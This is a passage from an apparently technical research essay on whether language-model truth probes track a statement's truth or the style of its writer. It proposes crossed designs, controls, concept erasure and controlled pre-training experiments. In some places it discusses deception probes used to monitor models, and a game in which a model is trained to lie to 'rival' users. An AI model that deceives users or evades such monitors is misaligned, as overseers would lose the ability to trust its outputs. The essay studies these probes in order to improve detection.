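A causal effect is nonetheless stronger evidence than a correlation, because a steering vector can change answers only if the model responds to it, whereas a probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment on Spanish translations, steering distinguished between two directions that had looked equally good as probes.

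A failed steering experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that adding the vectors for some concepts had no effect on a model's output, even though the concepts were present in its activations, because the vectors didn't line up with how the model turns activations into words. A model could therefore represent truth clearly and still not respond to a truthfulness vector.

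Style is also less able to affect the results in Marks and Tegmark's experiment than on TruthfulQA, because a model that answers only TRUE or FALSE can't improve its score by hedging, refusing or writing more formally. But their likelihood direction moved the verdicts nearly as far as their best truth direction did. The intervention showed that the model used information in each direction to reach its verdict, but it didn't show whether that information was about truth.

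## How to design an experiment that separates falsehood from the writer's style

Results from probes and steering are both hard to interpret because, in most of the data, the true statements are also more likely, more compliant with instructions or more soberly written. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so an experimenter needs true statements in the style of unreliable writers and false ones in the style of reliable writers.

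### When two labels always agree

If two labels agree on every training example, no probe trained on those examples can show which of the two it measures. Suppose every true sentence in a training set is sober and every false one is careless. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels, so it would return the same weights if "true" were renamed "sober" and "false" were renamed "careless". A perfect score on new sentences of the same two kinds wouldn't show which label the probe measures either, because the labels agree there too.

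Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a small game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt tells a language model the value of a secret flag, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite one. The answer it should give therefore always matches the true value in conversations with allies and always differs from it in conversations with rivals.

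Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game almost perfectly, then fitted probes to predict the flag's true value. A probe fitted only on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival ones, averaged over three training runs. It ranked them almost perfectly backwards, as we would expect if it followed the prescribed answer. Since the prescribed answer in rival conversations is the opposite of the true value, the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value on the same rival conversations.

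The two probes differed in training set size as well as in the mixture of conversations, with 700 examples for the mixed probe and about 350 for the other. Too little data would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5 rather than 0.006, so sample size is unlikely to explain the reversal, though it may have helped the mixed probe reach its perfect score. The prompt also stated the flag's value, so the mixed probe may have detected a copy of that number. Its success is therefore little evidence that a probe would work on facts the model has to recall.

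A probe trained on ambiguous data can still follow the right property. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, Jayabahu's probes trained only on ally conversations had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival conversations. But an experimenter could not have predicted from the ally conversations which property a probe would follow.

Style and truth labels that agree on nearly every statement cause a milder version of the problem, because only the exceptions help separate the two. If the labels agree on 95% of a test set, an experimenter needs about 500 statements to expect 25 exceptions. At 99% agreement, the experimenter needs about 2,500.

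### A crossed design

Writing the exceptions deliberately is more efficient. In a crossed design, every fact has a true and a false version, and each version is written in both the style of reliable writers and the style of unreliable ones. The last column gives the average scores of an imaginary probe.

| Sentence | True? | Style | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound travels faster in water than in air." | Yes | Sober | 2.0 |
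| "Sound travels faster in air than in water." | No | Sober | 0.8 |
| "ok so sound goes WAY faster in water then in air!!!" | Yes | Careless | 1.2 |
| "ok so sound goes WAY faster in air then in water!!!" | No | Careless | 0.0 |

Within each style, the true and false sentences contain the same words in a different order, so a classifier that counted words couldn't tell them apart. All four sentences are also about the same subject, so comparing them removes any effect of the subject on the score.

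A simple model of the score is

*s* = β_T·*T* + β_W·*W* + β_TW·*T*·*W* + ε

Here *T* is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and *W* is 1 for the style of reliable writers and 0 for the style of unreliable ones. β_T is the effect of truth, β_W is the effect of style, and β_TW is how much larger the effect of truth is in the style of reliable writers. ε is random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The formula omits a constant, which wouldn't affect the ranking.

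The scores in the table follow from β_T = 1.2, β_W = 0.8 and no interaction. If ε follows a bell curve, the AUROC for any two groups is Φ(gap/√2), where the gap is the difference between their average scores. The same probe can then look excellent or poor depending on the comparison:

- Sober truths score 2.0 higher than careless falsehoods, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.
- Within either style, truths score 1.2 higher than falsehoods, which gives 0.80.
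- Careless truths score only 0.4 higher than sober falsehoods, which gives 0.61.

A test set in which style and truth agree can't distinguish this probe from one that follows only truth or only style.

| Probe | β_T | β_W | Style agrees with truth | Same style | Style conflicts with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only | 2.0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
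| Style only | 0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

An overall AUROC can hide these differences. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use a formula that breaks it into parts:

AUROC = Σ ω_gh × AUROC_gh

Here *g* is the style of the true statement in a pair, *h* is the style of the false one, and ω_gh is the share of true–false pairs with that combination. In a balanced crossed set, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pairs, and the probe that follows both properties has an overall AUROC of 0.78. If instead 90% of the true statements are sober and 90% of the false ones are careless, pairs of a sober truth and a careless falsehood make up 81% of the total, and pairs of a careless truth and a sober falsehood make up only 1%. The overall AUROC rises to 0.90, and the probe's weakness on that 1% hardly affects it. An experimenter should therefore report the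 AUROC for each of the four combinations.

### What a positive effect of truth leaves open

A large β_T and a β_W near zero would support the statement-truth reading. The simplest version of the writer-reliability reading predicts the reverse. But a false statement is itself a sign of an unreliable writer, so a probe that tracks writer reliability could also show an effect of truth.

An experimenter could test whether a probe tracks the writer's reliability by placing several plainly worded statements by the same writer before the one being scored, and making them all true or all false. A probe that tracks reliability should give a true statement a lower score after false statements than after true ones, while a probe that tracks the statement's own truth should give it about the same score in both cases. The earlier statements should be on subjects unrelated to the scored statement. The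 experimenter should compare the effects of true and false earlier statements, rather than compare either with having no earlier statements, because Schouten and colleagues found that even random characters before a statement could change its score.

Whether earlier sentences are true or false affects how models answer. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on completing statements about which languages people speak. The model gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. This result concerns the model's predictions, and we would need the crossed experiment to learn whether truth probes show the same effect.

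Likelihood can also be mistaken for either effect, so the test claims should include truths that sound wrong and falsehoods that sound right. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives an example of a surprising truth: a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. In the study, models saw obviously true and obviously false claims and were then tested on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pre-training progressed, the models switched back and forth between following what was true and what sounded true. A result from one saved version of a model may therefore not hold for a slightly later one.

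### Shifted scores and lost separation

Careless writing can lower all of a probe's scores by the same amount, or it can make true and false statements harder for the probe to tell apart. The table gives an example of each, with a cut-off at 0.

| Text | Average, true | Average, false | AUROC | Truths called false | Falsehoods called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
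| Careless, with a shift | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.92 | 42% | 4% |
| Careless, with lost separation | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.66 | 38% | 38% |

If the representation tracks the writer's reliability, a careless style should lower the truth scores of all statements, making true ones look less true and false ones easier to catch. If the model simply has trouble understanding the text, the scores of true and false statements should become harder to tell apart. An AUROC calculated within each style, as with the rewritten medical questions and the misspelt facts, can detect only the second effect.

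The loss of separation appears in the formula as a positive β_TW. Because *W* is either 0 or 1, β_W alone is the effect of style on false statements. The average effect across true and false statements, β_W + β_TW/2, is 0.8 for the shift in the table and 0 for the loss of separation. An experimenter who reported only β_W could therefore mistake one for the other.

### Which probe to test

A probe's β_W can come from its training data or from the model. If an experimenter trains a probe on true statements written soberly and false statements written carelessly, a large β_W would show that the probe learned the style difference in its training set, but not that the model links careless writing with falsehood.

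A probe fitted on templated facts is more informative. Its training sentences all have the same style, so it can't learn directly that carefully written text tends to be true. If it still gives true statements lower scores when they are written carelessly, the model's activations must vary with style along the direction that separates true from false templated sentences. We would expect this if the model treats careless writing as a sign of error, though unfamiliar text might move the activations in the same direction by chance.

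A probe fitted on all four versions is the best choice for practical use, but it is the worst choice for testing whether the model's truth representation tracks falsehood or style. Style is unrelated to truth in the probe's training data, so fitting tends to cancel any effect of style, as it may have done with the varied styles in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. A small β_W in such a probe would show that balancing the data worked, but the model might still associate style with truth.

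### Controls

The experiment has to use facts that the model can recall. Otherwise a small β_T could reflect missing knowledge rather than a failure of the probe. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions that the model got wrong, and the same check would work here. It should also cover the careless versions, because a misspelt sentence that the model can't restate correctly tests whether the model can parse it as well as how the model represents truth.

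Matching length is fairly easy, but even small differences matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The incorrect solutions followed a consistent false rule and were on average 0.58 characters shorter. In the smallest model, correct solutions received 43.5% of the probability overall but 46.7% where the lengths were equal, so the length difference accounted for nearly half of the model's apparent preference for falsehood.

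Perplexity is harder to match, since careless spelling is unpredictable almost by definition. One solution is to use several unreliable styles, including fluent ones such as those of a tabloid or a confident conspiracy theorist, which can be correctly spelt and as predictable as an encyclopedia. If β_W appeared for misspelt posts but disappeared for tabloid prose with the same perplexity as an encyclopedia, likelihood would be the better explanation. An experimenter could also control for perplexity statistically when estimating β_W, but this works poorly if the two styles barely overlap in perplexity.

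Some writers and topics should be kept entirely out of the probe's training data. *TRACE* (2025), a system that rates the reliability of web pages, held out whole sources in the same way. A style experiment also needs many writers of each kind. Suppose writers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. With five writers per group, the standard error of β_W is 0.32, however many sentences each writer contributes. With 20 per group, it is 0.16, which is small enough to measure an effect of 0.8 fairly precisely.

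A language model can rewrite statements quickly, but it can also caricature careless writing, alter the fact, or leave traces of machine writing in only one style. People should therefore rewrite some of the statements too, so that the experimenter can compare results for the human and machine versions. Every version should be rewritten, including the sober one, because if only the careless sentences were edited, a probe could respond to the editing rather than the style. Human judges can then check that each rewrite makes the same claim and that the careless versions seem to come from less reliable writers.

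A simple baseline classifier trained only on style features (word counts, length and punctuation) can check whether the four groups are balanced. It should be near chance at predicting whether a sentence is true. It should be very good at predicting a sentence's style, because otherwise the experiment hasn't varied style enough to detect an effect.

The random directions in Al Zami and colleagues' experiment showed that chance isn't always the right comparison for a probe, so an experimenter should also calculate β_T and β_W for several hundred random directions. The experimenter should treat a probe's effect as meaningful only if it is larger than nearly all the effects for the random directions.

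The probe should stay the same across styles. In a simpler version of the flag game, Jayabahu used 14 differently worded prompts with the same Llama-3.1-8B model. When Jayabahu fitted a new probe for each prompt, the AUROCs on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. With a single fixed probe, they ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on ally conversations.

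Another reason to keep the probe fixed is that an experimenter who fitted a new one for every style could easily mistake variation due to the training prompt for an effect of style. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training prompt explained 71.0% of the variation in how well deception probes performed on Llama 3.3 70B, and about as much on Gemma 2 9B.

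A fixed probe can also fail on new material even when the information is present. When Jayabahu applied a fixed probe to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the flag's value, the AUROC fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. Reporting both kinds of probe would show whether the information had disappeared or only moved to another direction. The choice of layer also matters, because many of the ally-only probes worked in earlier layers and reversed in later ones. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer for most of their probes using held-out training data, which prevents an experimenter from picking the layer with the most striking test result.

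### Removing and adding a style direction

The crossed design shows whether scores change with style. Changing the activations directly can show whether the model uses its representation of style to produce those scores.

The first test is to remove style information at an early layer and apply a fixed truth probe at a later one. If the probe tracks the truth of the statement, its scores for true and false sentences should stay about as far apart as before. If it tracks how reliable the model infers the writer to be from style, the gap between its scores for sober and careless text should disappear. Some of the gap between true and false sentences might remain even then, because the model could still infer the writer's reliability from what the statement claims.

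*LEACE* (2023) introduces a standard method for removing a property. Its name stands for least-squares concept erasure. The method gives sober and careless text the same average activation while changing the activations as little as possible. On the data used to fit the method, no linear classifier can then predict the style with a lower average loss than a constant guess. The formula is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *M*⁺*PM*(*h* − μ)

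Here μ is the average activation. The matrix *M* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the direction in which the rescaled activations correlate with style, and *M*⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations already average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction, the method only removes their component along the style direction.

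Removal can be badly misleading if style and truth go together in the data used to find the style direction. In the earlier example, truth and style were each +1 or −1 and agreed in 90% of statements. If half the statements are true, the method turns an activation (*t*, *s*) into (*t* − 0.8*s*, 0). A probe that reads only the first number originally gives every truth 1 and every falsehood −1. After the removal, it gives these scores:

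| | Sober | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| False | −1.8 | −0.2 |

The average gap between true and false statements has shrunk from 2 to 0.72. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the probe had depended on style, although its scores did not depend on style at the start. The style has not disappeared either, since true statements in a careless style now score much higher than those in a sober style.

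He and colleagues prove that when two properties are associated, any method of this kind that equalises the averages for one must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the first detectable within groups. They propose equalising the averages separately within each group, in this case among true statements and among false ones. In the example, that would remove only the second number and leave the gap at 2. They tested this on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, so its performance on a language model's activations is still unknown. A balanced crossed set avoids the conflict because the two properties are not associated in it.

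A classifier trained to find the style direction may also pick up falsehood if the two are correlated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a classifier can rely partly on a correlated property even when the intended one would give perfect accuracy by itself. This happens if the correlated property helps with the examples closest to the decision boundary. In their experiments, repeatedly removing the intended property destroyed more of the useful information as the correlation grew, until the main classifier was only guessing.

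Removing style from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recover it from other tokens. *LEACE* addresses this by applying its method to each layer in turn. An experimenter should then check that a newly trained style classifier fails at the layer the truth probe uses, and compare the result with that of removing random directions.

The second test adds style instead of removing it. We subtract the average careless activation from the average sober one to get a vector *v*, then add *v* to careless sentences or subtract it from sober ones. We have to do this at an earlier layer than the probe. At the same layer, adding α*v* changes every score by α(*w*·*v*), where *w* is the probe's weight vector, and we can calculate that without running the model. The writer-reliability reading predicts that an earlier shift toward careless text will lower the score of a true, sober sentence.

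The experimenter then reverses the roles of truth and style by removing the truth direction and checking whether a style classifier still works. The experimenter can also add a truth vector while the model continues a carelessly written post, then count the spelling mistakes. If the vector represents only truth, the next claim may become more accurate without the spelling improving, whereas both should improve if the vector represents a reliable writer.

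Existing results don't settle whether truth representations track falsehood or the writer's style. Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between average activations for true and false sentences and added it to Llama-3-8B's activations after a run of false sentences. This made the right answer more probable. The vector could have strengthened the model's representation of the fact or made the model treat the text as more reliable. The result can't distinguish the two because a one-word answer has no style to examine.

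Experimenters may also overlook a style and so fail to vary it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a way to search for such styles. The researchers had a language model read the texts that activated each principal component most and least, then fitted probes using only the components that seemed to represent deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one using the best possible selection of components on one unfamiliar dataset, but only 25% on another. The directions that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to reflect surface features of the training source.

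### Training models on different corpora

None of these tests can show why a model links style with truth, because nobody controlled its pre-training data. Researchers could control that data by training small models from scratch.

A good starting point is the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained very small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with no difference in wording. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. A model can therefore develop a truth direction even when true and false statements don't differ in style.

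However, this experiment has the same labelling problem as the ally conversations. The two statements in a sequence were either both correct or both random, so "this statement is true" and "this source is truthful" were almost the same label. A better experiment would use writers who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world had such writers, but it identified each one with a token, so it did not test the effect of style.

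Each document in the new experiment could contain several statements about invented facts, all by the same writer. Half the documents would come from reliable writers, who are right 95% of the time, and half from unreliable writers, who are right 55% of the time. The three corpora would differ only in how often reliable writers use the sober style and unreliable writers use the careless style.

| Corpus | Writers whose style matches their reliability | Sober statements that are true | Careless statements that are true | β_W if the model learns to link style with truth |
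|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style predicts truth | 90% | 91% | 59% | Positive |
| Style is uninformative | 50% | 75% | 75% | Near zero |
| Style predicts falsehood | 10% | 59% | 91% | Negative |

The experimenter would fit the truth probe on statements in a third, neutral style and apply it to sober and careless versions of facts the probe hadn't seen. If the probe responds only to a statement's truth, β_W should be about the same in all three corpora. The third corpus helps distinguish a learned association from the difficulty of reading careless text, because misspellings might lower the scores in every corpus, but only a learned association would reverse the effect.

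In all three corpora, three-quarters of the statements are true, so a probe could succeed by identifying the more common version of a fact. To prevent this, the unreliable writers should all make the same mistake about a small set of facts. If reliable writers get those facts right 95% of the time and unreliable writers always get them wrong, the false version will make up 52.5% of the mentions. A probe that scores the true version higher must then be tracking something other than frequency.

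If each fact has many false versions, a model that merely reproduces frequencies will give each one a low probability and appear to prefer the truth. In the largest model from Krestnikov's main experiment, the correct solution beat a single incorrect one in 87.4% of comparisons, but it received only 59.0% of the probability when compared with all the possible errors combined. Giving each invented fact a single false version, of the same length as the true one, would avoid this problem.

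The closest existing study is *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which trained LLaMA2-7B further on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. When a newspaper-style biography disagreed with one written like a novel, the model gave the newspaper's version more probability in 63.9% of tests. It preferred correctly spelt biographies to misspelt ones in 59.5% of tests, including 74.5% of those about birth dates but only 48.1% of those about university subjects.

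Li and colleagues then changed how often each style agreed with other, neutrally written biographies. When the newspaper and novel styles had equal support, the model's preference for newspapers disappeared. When novels had nine times as much support, the model preferred novels, even for people whose training biographies included no supporting text. This is good evidence that a model can learn to prefer a style because it agrees more often with other training text. But the study measured which facts the model learned and didn't use truth probes, so the effect may not appear in a probe's scores.

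Small models may also fail to show an effect that larger ones have. In Li and colleagues' tests, the preference for newspapers grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who marked reliable and unreliable definitions with random tags, compared Pythia models of different sizes and first saw a noticeable difference in learning at about 1 billion parameters. They also found the effect in models trained from scratch, so it doesn't depend on ordinary pre-training. If β_W stayed the same across the three corpora in a small model, the next step would be to train a larger existing model further on each corpus. That model would start with whatever links between style and truth it had learned from the web, so the experimenter would need to measure β_W before and after the extra training.
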